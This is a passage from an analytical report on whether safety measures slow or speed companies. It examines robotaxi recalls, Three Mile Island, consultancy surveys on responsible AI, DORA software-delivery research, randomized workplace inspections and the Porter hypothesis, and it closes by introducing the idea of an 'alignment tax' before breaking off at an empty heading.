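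These results make it likely that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but they don't establish that safety made Waymo grow or that its cars were safer than Cruise's. The institute counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report, against 89 for Waymo, including those with a person supervising. But Cruise hadn't published its mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate its crash rate.

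Several other things could explain Waymo's lead. It started years before Cruise, and Alphabet could afford to wait longer for a profit than a carmaker could. Its technology may have been better. It also gained from Cruise's absence, since anyone in San Francisco who wanted a driverless taxi in 2024 had little choice. Luck may have mattered too. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged fell in front of it because another car had hit her, and she might have fallen in front of a Waymo instead.

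Because Waymo avoided a suspension like Cruise's, it could keep adding cars and cities while Cruise had to rebuild its relations with regulators. Waymo's caution probably saved it time in those years, but it had already spent eleven years reaching its first public service. If Cruise had avoided its accident, Waymo's slow start might now look like a serious mistake.

Waymo's experience on freeways shows that caution offers only limited protection. The company tested on freeways for years before offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).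 Freeway rides gradually returned from late July.

The corrections didn't work well enough. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. The company said there had been no injuries or collisions.

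By the end of the month Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), one concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways.

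No one could have foreseen this from Waymo's impressive crash figures, because they compare its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, not freeways. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, added that Waymo constantly changes its software, so data from past miles is an imperfect guide to how the current cars perform.

The damage to Waymo so far is small compared with Cruise's suspension. California restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. That is about twice as many as in April 2025, so its growth had already slowed considerably before the ban.

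### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The plant's other reactor was undamaged but stayed shut until 1985.

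Other utilities lost time. Reactors of the same make shut down within weeks for changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for nearly a year, and then required every American plant, however good its utility's record, to improve its control room, training and emergency plans.

The regulator had a reason to treat the plants alike. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake before recovering in time, but the lesson hadn't reached Three Mile Island. The problem therefore extended beyond one careless company, and other plants might have had similar accidents. The utilities seem to have agreed, because before the end of 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

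The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island delayed plants that were already running or under construction, which supports John Thornhill's warning that one company's failure can slow its competitors. But the accident can't be the main reason American utilities stopped ordering plants, because orders had already fallen from about forty reactors in 1973 to two in 1978. It gave utilities another reason not to start ordering again.

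### What keeps a setback with one firm

For a failure to slow only the firm responsible, investigators must be able to trace the fault to something its competitors don't share. They traced the Comet crashes to the plane's cabin and the MAX crashes to MCAS, so nobody had to ground the Boeing 707 or the Airbus A320. Investigators also traced the Three Mile Island accident, but to equipment and training that other plants had too. If investigators can't find the cause, they can't rule out the same fault in competitors' products.

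A regulator also needs the power to stop one firm without stopping the rest. California issues separate permits to each robotaxi company and for different kinds of operation. It could therefore suspend Cruise's driverless cars but let the company keep testing with safety drivers, and later ban Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. If California had only been able to allow or forbid all driverless cars, the city attorney's wider demands would have been harder to resist. But a regulator that can single out a firm may not do so. The nuclear regulator licensed each reactor separately and still tightened the rules for all of them.

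Customers can abandon a product even if no regulator has banned it. Someone who distrusts Cruise may still order a Waymo, but only if the companies seem different enough that Cruise's accident doesn't discredit both. Published safety records could help customers tell companies apart, but Waymo was the only robotaxi company whose mileage the insurance institute could use. Households in 1979 couldn't choose which reactor supplied their electricity, so people who had lost confidence could only oppose nuclear power in general.

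An incident at a frontier AI lab could easily hurt that lab alone, because its models carry its name and customers can switch to a competitor. But frontier labs train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous fault in one lab's model might also be present in the others, and the incident may hurt those labs too.

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its closest rival. An accident that delays only that lab by a year would put it six months behind, while one that delays every lab by a year would leave its lead unchanged. A lab that cares mainly about its lead therefore has a strong reason to prevent accidents that would stop only itself, and a much weaker one to prevent the industry-wide disaster that Thornhill warns about.

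## What do company surveys say about responsible AI and speed, and can they be believed?

Consultancies extend the good brakes argument, claiming that companies that govern AI carefully do better even when nothing goes wrong. They call this kind of governance responsible AI, a loose term that covers written principles, staff training, oversight committees, audits, and monitoring of AI systems in use.

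Supporters of the "good brakes" argument usually take their figures from five surveys. The accounting and consulting firms EY (2025) and PwC (2025) each ran one. The management consultancy McKinsey published *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), and Gartner, which sells research and advice about technology, published *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025). The oldest is a 2022 study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the journal MIT Sloan Management Review, which Mills, Singer and colleagues summarise in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*.

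| Survey | Who answered | Headline result | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | 975 top executives with some responsibility for AI, at companies with revenue over $1 billion | Companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth | Audits, tax advice and consulting |
| PwC, 2025 | 310 US business leaders, directors or above | 58% said responsible AI improves the return on AI investment | Audits, consulting and checks on clients' AI |
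| McKinsey, 2025–26 | People who oversee AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations | Those spending $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to report large profits from AI | Consulting |
| Gartner, 2025 | 360 people at organisations with at least 250 staff, excluding IT software | Those that regularly assess their AI were over three times as likely to get high value from it | Research and advice |
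| Mills and colleagues, 2022 | More than 1,000 executives | 43% of leaders in responsible AI said it had accelerated innovation, against 17% of others | Consulting |

### What the executives were answering

PwC reports that nearly 60% of executives say responsible AI "boosts ROI and efficiency", but the wording of the question, which PwC to its credit published, undermines that headline. The survey asked what respondents thought were "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" by governing AI responsibly, and let them choose as many answers as they liked. Because PwC asked for an opinion about organisations in general, a director whose company had no AI governance and had never earned any money from AI could honestly have chosen that answer. When PwC asked more than 4,000 chief executives what AI had done for their own companies, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs, according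 to Tech.co's *Study*.

Of the five studies, only BCG's has a headline about speed. BCG (2022) describes a full sample of 1,093 executives from companies with revenue over $100 million, and counts 16% of companies as leaders because their responsible AI programmes were fully mature. The executives reported the benefits they credited to these programmes. A company with hardly any programme has little to credit to it, so this method creates part of the gap between leaders and other companies. Even among the leaders, 57% did not report faster innovation.

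Later editions don't settle the question. In 2023 the same partners found that companies whose chief executive took a hands-on role in responsible AI reported 58% more business benefits. By 2026 they were asking a panel of experts about AI's effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* (2026).

EY compared companies that had a particular measure with companies that didn't, which is better than asking for opinions, but its press release doesn't include the wording of the questions. Companies with monitoring were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. These are relative figures, so if 45% of companies without monitoring reported better revenue growth, about 60% of those with it did. Companies had already adopted seven of EY's ten measures on average, and fewer than 2% of respondents had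 no plans to adopt them, so EY had almost no ungoverned companies for comparison.

Four months earlier, in the first wave of the same survey, EY (2025) had reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. Companies can't have changed that much over one summer, so the two waves probably measured different things. EY's longer article, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, calls responsible AI a performance lever and adds that "the latest data proves it". The data better fits the article's later description of a "symbiotic relationship", in which governance and performance may each improve the other.

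Gartner's list of governance practices includes expanding AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users, and organisations that could do this were 3.3 times as likely to report higher value. But companies normally expand a tool because it has worked, so the supposed cause is very close to being the result. Kjell Carlsson, the Gartner analyst who presented the findings, gave a more careful account than the headline, saying that some governance practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance.

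McKinsey has the most useful finding for the permission route. Nearly two thirds of its respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. If they are right, better safeguards would speed up adoption. However, McKinsey chose respondents who work on AI governance, risk or investment, and a risk manager is more likely than a salesperson to see risk as the main problem. When EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior decision-makers in the United States, most were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of running AI models, which better safeguards would do little to address.

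Estimates of how often AI goes wrong differ widely between surveys. McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations had reported AI-related incidents, while EY found that 99% had lost money from AI-related risks. The two firms were evidently counting different things, since EY's list of risks included harm to a company's sustainability goals.

None of the headline results measures how much time governance takes. PwC itself warns that oversight committees can become a bottleneck if they have to review every AI system.

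### A thousand firms where governance does nothing

Well-run companies are more likely to set up AI governance and to succeed with AI, and that alone can produce results like these. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms are well run and that governance has no effect on success. Of those 300, 80% have AI governance and 60% succeed with AI. Of the other 700, 20% have governance and 20% succeed.

| | Firms with governance | Of these, successful | Firms without governance | Of these, successful |
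|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 240 | 144 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| The rest | 140 | 28 (20%) | 560 | 112 (20%) |
| All firms | 380 | 172 (45%) | 620 | 148 (24%) |

In each row for a single type of firm, the success rate is the same with and without governance. But across all 1,000 firms, 45% of those with governance succeed, compared with 24% of those without it. A consultancy could accurately announce that firms with AI governance are nearly twice as likely to succeed. If one of the other 560 firms bought a governance programme in response, its chance of success would stay at 20%.

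The ratio in this example is 1.9, the same figure Gartner gives for organisations that buy governance products from outside suppliers. If 80% of well-run firms and 10% of the rest succeeded instead, with everything else unchanged, firms with governance would be 3.2 times as likely to succeed as those without it, even though governance would still have no effect.

Some evidence suggests that real companies resemble the ones in the table. PwC (2026) surveyed 1,217 senior executives and found that the companies doing best with AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to have a responsible AI framework and 1.5 times as likely to have a governance board. But PwC's *Want ROI from AI?*, which presents the same study, groups governance with strategy, investment, data, technology, workforce and innovation as the foundations of success. A company that is good at most of these would probably do well without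 the board. BCG's finding about hands-on chief executives has a similar problem, since a chief executive who is interested in responsible AI is probably also interested in making AI profitable.

Researchers can try to separate these effects by comparing well-run firms only with other well-run firms. This works perfectly in the invented example, but in practice nobody has a reliable list of well-run firms, and size, industry and past profits are only rough substitutes.

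### Money, missing firms and generous managers

Successful companies can also afford to spend more on governance. This is a particular problem for McKinsey's comparison, because few companies can spend $25 million on responsible AI. If that were 5% of a company's AI budget, the whole budget would be $500 million. A company with that much to spend is probably very large and has quite likely already found profitable uses for AI. McKinsey concludes that investment in responsible AI is "not a tax on innovation", but it could be one that only rich companies can afford.

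A single survey can't establish whether a company's responsible AI practices or its speed came first. BCG did look at the order, and Mills and colleagues report nearly 30% fewer AI failures among companies that put expanding their responsible AI programme ahead of expanding AI. That could be a benefit of planning ahead. It could also mean that these companies used less AI and so had fewer systems that could fail. In that case, their slower pace would count against the good brakes argument.

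Surveys also miss companies that tried AI and gave up. Suppose 100 firms with governance and 100 without it try AI, and 40 in each group succeed. Governed firms learn early from audits that a project isn't working, so 40 of their 60 unsuccessful firms drop AI, compared with 10 of 60 in the other group. If a consultancy then surveys only firms that still use AI, it finds that 67% of governed firms succeeded (40 of 60), compared with 44% of ungoverned firms (40 of 90), even though the true rate was 40% in both groups.

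Missing firms can also distort the result in the other direction. In Gartner's *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025), 45% of leaders at organisations with advanced AI practices said their AI projects stayed in use for at least three years, against 20% at less advanced ones. If poorly governed companies abandon AI more often, a survey will miss more failures among them than among other companies, and so understate the benefits of governance.

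The same executive usually describes both the governance and its results, and some people give more favorable answers than others. Suppose there are 200 managers at companies that don't really differ. Half are generous and have an 80% chance of saying yes to any flattering question. The other half are cautious and have a 40% chance. Then 120 managers will say they have good governance, and 80 of those (67%) will also say that AI has raised revenue. Of the 80 who don't claim good governance, only 40 (50%) will claim higher revenue. Managers who report good governance are thus a third more likely to report higher revenue, which is almost exactly EY's figure for monitoring and revenue growth. A fairly ordinary difference in temperament would be enough to produce EY's figure, though this doesn't prove that it did.

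Executives' reports about governance in particular are open to doubt. When EY asked its respondents to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. The figure was 6% among chief executives and about a quarter among technology chiefs, who did best. EY relies on these same people to report whether their company's controls are in place. BCG had noticed a similar problem in an earlier survey, judging that 55% of respondents had overestimated how mature their responsible AI programmes were, according to BizTechReports' *Latest News & Executive Interviews*.

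Finally, a publisher that sells governance services chooses which results to headline. BCG sponsored the 2022 research, as Sayed (2022) notes in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. One of the full report's three main authors is a BCG partner who helps clients design responsible AI programmes, according to the biographies in Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022). Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is accurate. EY's survey covered ten measures and reported on at least five business outcomes, which allows fifty comparisons. Even if none of the measures had any effect, two or three comparisons would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and a press release has room for only a few findings.

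Responsible AI may still help companies a good deal. But these surveys would have produced much the same results whether it did or not, so they are very weak evidence either way.

### Software teams that release often

Google Cloud's DORA group (the name stands for DevOps Research and Assessment) has better evidence. It studies how teams deliver software, and its research goes back more than a decade. For DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered a survey in June and July 2025. Each described one application or service, using five measures:

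- lead time, from when a developer commits a change to when users have it
- how often the team releases changes
- how long it takes to recover from a failed release
- the share of releases that need an immediate fix
- the share of releases that are unplanned and follow an incident

DORA combines the first three into throughput and the last two into instability. It then sorts teams into seven groups using these scores and others, such as burnout. Two of the groups, each with 20% of respondents, are fast and stable. Another 10% struggle with speed and stability. DORA concludes from this that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth".

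The finding is real, but it doesn't show that stability automatically brings speed. The teams with both may simply be better teams, just as a skilled driver in a good car may be both faster and safer than a poor driver in an old one. Either driver would still be safer at a lower speed. DORA also found that 15% of respondents, a group it calls stable and methodical, have reliable systems but release at a slower pace.

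However, the pattern has a believable mechanism, which the consultancy surveys mostly lack. If a team releases one small change at a time, it can easily see which change caused a problem and undo it. Automated tests catch many mistakes before they reach users. The software writer Gene Kim, who worked on the early research, recalls in the report's foreword that teams once released about once a year because each release was so dangerous. Good tests and quick recovery made frequent releases tolerable, which is a fairly pure example of the engineering route.

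DORA's measures make the case look slightly stronger than it is. Quick recovery from failure counts as throughput, so a team that gets better at repairing damage scores as faster even if it releases nothing sooner. DORA also measures failures as a share of releases, so a team can lower its failure rate while having more failures. A team that releases once a month and fails 20% of the time has about 2.4 failures a year, while one that releases on 250 days a year and fails 5% of the time has 12.5. The second team's failures are probably smaller and shorter, but there are about five times as many. That is usually a good trade-off for office software, but it would be a terrible one if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

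AI has since suddenly sped up software teams, and their stability has suffered. In DORA's 2024 research, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget (2025). By 2025 the link with throughput had turned positive, but more AI use was still associated with more instability. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report both more effectiveness and more instability. The estimated effects are modest, and they too are self-reported.

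Harvey and DeBellis (2025) argue in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that without robust control systems, a greater volume of change leads to instability. Kim compares the change to going from walking at four miles an hour to driving at 50. As evidence that controls matter, Kim describes a trial at Adidas, where teams with fast feedback and loosely connected software gained 20% to 30% in productivity from AI, while teams tied to a slow central system gained little or nothing. The trial fits the good brakes argument well, but Adidas didn't choose at random which teams had fast feedback, and loosely connected software is easier to change whether or not anyone is worried about mistakes.

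According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI puts the rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) at 242% and the rise in monthly incidents at nearly 60%. The report's financial model assumes a smaller change, a rise in the share of failed releases from 5% to 6%. The two incident figures can't easily describe the same teams, because pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, and AI normally increases them. The direction is the same as in 2024 and 2025, but the size of the problem is very uncertain.

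Some companies measure software work directly instead of asking people about it. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* (2025) draws on records from more than 10,000 developers, who completed 21% more tasks with AI and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations delivered software no faster. Powell and Schmitt's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analyses more than 28 million automated runs that build, test and release code. Average throughput rose by 59%, with nearly all of the gain among the top teams. In both cases, writing code faster was not enough to get it to customers faster. Slow checks may be holding the other teams back, but these totals can't distinguish them from slow approvals or poor planning. Both companies also sell tools to software teams.

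DORA's sponsors also have commercial interests, and Google sells AI coding tools. Yet DORA published two years of results in which AI use was associated with less stable software. That makes its reports more trustworthy than a survey in which every finding favours the publisher's services.

### A survey that could answer the question

A useful survey would start with companies that don't yet have AI governance and follow all of them for several years, including any that give up on AI. It would measure speed from records, such as how many days an AI tool took to go from proposal to launch and how many employees were still using it six months later. An outside auditor would check which governance measures each company had adopted, so that nobody rated both the governance and its effect on speed. The researchers would also publish their questions and commit in advance to reporting every comparison.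 *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) already does part of this by linking each area of responsible AI to specific measures and numbered survey questions, so readers can see what a high score involves.

With such records, researchers could compare each company's change in pace with the change at similar companies that adopted governance later. Without that comparison, an executive might sincerely credit a new oversight committee for faster AI launches, even if similar companies without one had sped up more.

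Companies would still choose when to adopt governance, and better-run ones might adopt it earlier. A large company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of its divisions introduce the new controls first, although such randomised studies are rare.

Even a perfect survey of this sort would describe companies that use AI, most of which buy it from someone else. A bank that monitors its chatbot may feel able to offer it to more customers, which raises adoption speed and earns money for the lab that built the model. The lab has different decisions to make, such as whether to hold back a finished model for another month of tests while a rival prepares its own release. We can learn little about that decision from the bank's experience. Surveying the labs wouldn't help much either, because only a handful are at the frontier, and they differ in so many ways that comparing averages would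 be meaningless.

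## What do studies with stronger designs find?

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. The firms had no say in this, unlike the companies in the consultancy surveys. Researchers have also tracked thousands of firms for decades, studied a sudden scare about medical scanners, and run an experiment on managers. Most of this work is not about AI, but it provides better evidence than the surveys of how safety affects a business.

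### Random inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 firms that Cal/OSHA had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that it hadn't inspected. All were in dangerous industries and had a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better logs, so a workplace can seem to get more dangerous after a visit.

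Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Levine gave Congress these estimates of what the inspections did to the firms' growth:

| | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
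| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The estimates for employment and payroll are precise enough to rule out serious harm, but the estimate for sales, which is the closest of the three to a measure of speed, is not. The data are about as consistent with an 8% loss of sales as with an 8% gain. With the same uncertainty, a year-long project could finish a month early or a month late, a difference that matters a great deal in a race.

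Reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's evidence only "moderate", though Levine told Congress that it had the strength of a clinical trial. The researchers didn't know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn firms to inspect, so they had to build their own comparison group. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so using this comparison group probably didn't distort the results much.

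The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that the sample was 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

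*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the same programme, with each inspection preventing 9% of serious injuries over five years. The earlier figure did not adjust for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. Johnson and colleagues had also planned to report the business results in this paper but left them out, so the best-designed test of what inspections cost firms has had less attention than the injury figures.

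Both studies measure the effect of extra enforcement of rules that already applied to every firm. They can't show how much the rules themselves cost, because the uninspected firms were following many of them too.

Levine also estimated that an inspection saves an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If the savings were that large, it would be odd that firms needed an inspector to make them improve safety. Only about $33,000 of the estimate is savings in insurance claims. The rest is indirect costs, such as lost production, and is based on an insurer's survey in which 56% of executives thought that every dollar of direct injury costs brings two to five dollars of indirect ones. The estimate also doesn't subtract what the firms spent on fixing hazards, so it doesn't show whether safety paid for itself.

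Levine was sceptical of the evidence for a federal scheme that gives official recognition to safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a firm needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join, so all the members will seem to have improved after adopting the methods. Studies of whether certified AI companies do better will have the same problem.

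### The firms that survived in Oregon

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Mark Pagell and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Organisations with insurance claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days, or were likely to disable them permanently, survived up to 56% longer than those without such claims, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Pagell and colleagues had expected safe workplaces to help a company last, because good workers would want to join and stay.

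The pattern was strongest among large, old companies. Those with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, until the claims passed about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any company would reach. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. For small, young or fast-growing companies, expensive claims were more likely to reduce the chance of survival.

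The study is very large, but it is observational. Busy companies tend to have more accidents, as Aldrich found on the American railways, and they are also less likely to go bankrupt. Pagell and colleagues tried to control for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but had only rough proxies for some of these.

Having no claims is also a poor measure of safety effort. If each of ten workers has a 2% chance of a serious injury in a year, the firm has an 82% chance of a year without one. A firm twice as dangerous still has a 66% chance. Many of the "safe" organisations in Oregon must have been lucky. But such luck would tend to hide a difference between safe and unsafe firms rather than reverse it, so it can't explain why the firms with injuries did better.

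Firm size helps reconcile the results from Oregon and California. The California firms had an average of 34 employees, and in Oregon the survival advantage of having injuries mostly disappeared at about that size. A large company may also be able to leave the worker with much of the cost of an injury, just as the driver in the earlier model bears only a quarter of the loss. Pagell and colleagues conclude that the market won't produce safe workplaces by itself. Even if they are wrong about why firms with injuries last longer, their data don't support the idea that safety generally helps a company survive.

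### The Porter hypothesis

In the early 1990s Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive. He said a rule forces managers to look at waste they had been ignoring, and the improvements they find may be worth more than the cost of complying. Most economists disagreed because they thought a firm that could make money by polluting less would already be doing so.

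Researchers now divide the Porter hypothesis into three claims. The weak form is that regulation leads firms to innovate more. The narrow form is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let firms decide how to reach it, lead to more innovation than rules that dictate the method. The strong form is that firms gain more from this innovation than the regulation costs them.

Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 million, and the firm responds by inventing a process that saves $6 million. The weak form is true of this firm, even though the firm has still lost $4 million. The good brakes argument depends on something like the strong form, because a lab in a race wants a net gain, not just to recover part of what it spent.

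The weak form has held up fairly well. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, supports both the weak and the narrow forms. It found that regulation was generally associated with more green innovation and that flexible rules encouraged it. This is unsurprising, since a firm that has to cut pollution will probably invent ways to do so. The finding doesn't show whether firms innovated less in other areas.

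The strong form has much less support. When researchers pool estimates of productivity and competitiveness, the most common result is no statistically significant effect. Positive effects appear more often for whole countries and regions than for individual firms. This may be because a country gains when efficient firms take customers from inefficient ones, even though the inefficient firms lose business.

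In 2008, Lanoie and colleagues tested both forms together by separating the direct cost of regulation from any benefit from innovation. According to *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024), they found that regulation raised research spending but hurt business performance overall, because the gains from innovation were smaller than the direct cost.

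### What a radiation scare did to scanners

In October 2009 the FDA warned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had incorrectly set up a CT scanner, which combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture. More cases followed, and the New York Times published over 20 articles on medical radiation in two years.

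*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used the scare to study how makers of such machines respond when customers become afraid. It compared eight categories of patent for reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and dose control, with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. After 2010, the safety categories each gained about 1.8 more patents a year than the comparison suggested they would otherwise have had, an increase of about 110%.

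The percentage makes the increase look larger than it was, because each category would otherwise have had only 1.6 patents a year. In the strictest version of the analysis, which leaves out companies that also patented in the comparison group, the increase was 36%. But patents in the other categories stayed level, so companies don't seem to have neglected the rest of the machine to do the safety work.

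Applications to the FDA to sell new radiation scanners also rose by about 30% compared with other medical devices, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* adds that the number of new products rose more at large established companies than at small ones.

These findings fit the good brakes argument, but Galasso and Luo also found that the FDA took noticeably longer to approve radiation scanners, compared with other devices, from the last months of 2009. Doctors used the machines less, too. In data from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, high-radiation procedures fell by about 23% compared with low-radiation X-rays, and by about 32% in California and Alabama, where the hospitals in the FDA's investigation were located. Compared with MRI and ultrasound, which don't involve this kind of radiation, use of the procedures had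 still not recovered by 2017.

So development of safety features sped up, approval of each product slowed, and use of the technology fell. Some of the lost scans were probably unnecessary, and patients were better off without them. For a company paid per use, as AI labs often are, the fall in use would matter more than the extra patents.

Hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, which suggests that fear made them willing to pay for safety. Some of the new machines used an old technique for constructing images that manufacturers had long left unused. It allowed much lower doses but was slower and produced worse images.

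Galasso and Luo studied a scare, though, not a safety measure. The safer scanners may have kept use from falling further. To find out, researchers would have to compare the number of scans done afterwards at hospitals that got a safer scanner and at similar hospitals that kept the old one.

Fear of lawsuits can also sharply reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe their earlier study of medical implants, in which plastics suppliers came to face a much greater risk of being sued. The suppliers responded by restricting supplies, and innovation in implants fell sharply. Yet another of their studies found fewer new medical-device patents in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. A supplier that earns little from implants can leave the market to avoid lawsuits, whereas a company that depends on sales of a device has to make it safer.

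### Managers who read about AI rules

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, ran the only one of these studies that deals with AI directly. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at American companies with at least 50 employees, in health care, transport and retail. Each manager read a short text about AI, which the researchers assigned at random. The control group's text mentioned bias, safety and privacy but no laws. The other four texts described:

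- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies report on the effects of their AI systems
- the approach of the manager's own industry regulator
- existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights
- a Californian privacy law

Managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI over the next year, which averaged 3.4. Reading about the bill reduced the average by 0.55, or 16%. The reminder about existing laws reduced it by at least as much, even though no law had changed.

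The texts about industry regulators had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues infer that specific rules deter adoption less than general ones. That may be right, but the texts also differed in other ways. Managers in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, while managers in health care read that theirs intended to approve AI products before sale.

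Managers who had read about the bill also moved three percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from training staff and buying AI products. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), describes this as spending on strategy "including ethical issues". But the survey asked about strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy and didn't mention ethics, so we can't tell from it how much more managers would have spent on safety. Managers did rate safety as more important after reading any of the four texts.

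Respondents reported these plans in an online survey that took about seven minutes, years before most companies had used a modern AI model. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* acknowledges that the study measured intentions rather than behaviour, and that it examined the costs of regulation but not its benefits.

The second limit matters more here because the bill would have put duties on the company using the AI. Managers who read about it learned of extra work and legal risk, but got no new reason to trust the product. A fair test of the permission route would offer managers the same AI system with and without a certificate from an outside tester, then record how many bought it and how soon they put it to use.

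Still, the managers cut their plans when they thought about being sued under laws that already applied to them, which offers some support for Jake Sullivan's remark that uncertainty makes people cautious. If worry about liability holds adoption back, a test or certificate that reduced that worry might speed it up. But the experiment only added worry, so it can't show whether reducing worry would increase adoption.

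### Low costs and extra speed

These studies give better support to the claim that safety does little harm to firms than to the claim that it speeds them up. Two sets of random inspections made workplaces safer, or probably did, with no visible harm to the firms. None of the studies shows that a company sold more or moved faster because it became safer. The closest evidence is the rise in applications for new scanners, which came with slower approvals and fewer scans.

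Sceptics can cite Oregon and the negative net effect that Lanoie and colleagues found as evidence that safety is expensive. The inspections provide stronger evidence about cause and effect than either of these, but they put only mild pressure on firms. An inspector lists the site's hazards and perhaps imposes a fine, and the firm fixes what it must while production continues.

The sales figures from California are as consistent with a small loss as with a small gain. Supporters of the good brakes argument could therefore reply that safety may add a little speed, too little for these studies to detect.

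A low cost would still be important, because a government could then require the safety work without doing much damage, and a lab that cared about safety could afford it. How well this evidence applies to AI depends on the practice. Adding an automatic check that runs while engineers keep working is fairly similar to fitting a guard to a machine. Holding back a finished model for two months is more like closing the factory, which Cal/OSHA did not randomly assign firms to do.

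## Do safety techniques make AI models better and easier to sell?

California's workplace inspections reduced injuries without visibly harming the firms. At least one AI safety technique has also improved the product. The training that made language models less likely to produce false or abusive text made them far more useful. Other safeguards, such as filters against misuse, mainly add cost, and most customers have little reason to pay for them.

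Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly before safety training and 78% afterwards, and a safety filter adds 5% to the cost of running it. The tax is then two percentage points of accuracy plus 5% of running costs. If the training had instead raised accuracy to 83%, the accuracy part of the tax would be negative, and even a lab that cared nothing about safety would want the training. The quality route depends on safety techniques that improve the model in this way.

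### How a small model beat a large one

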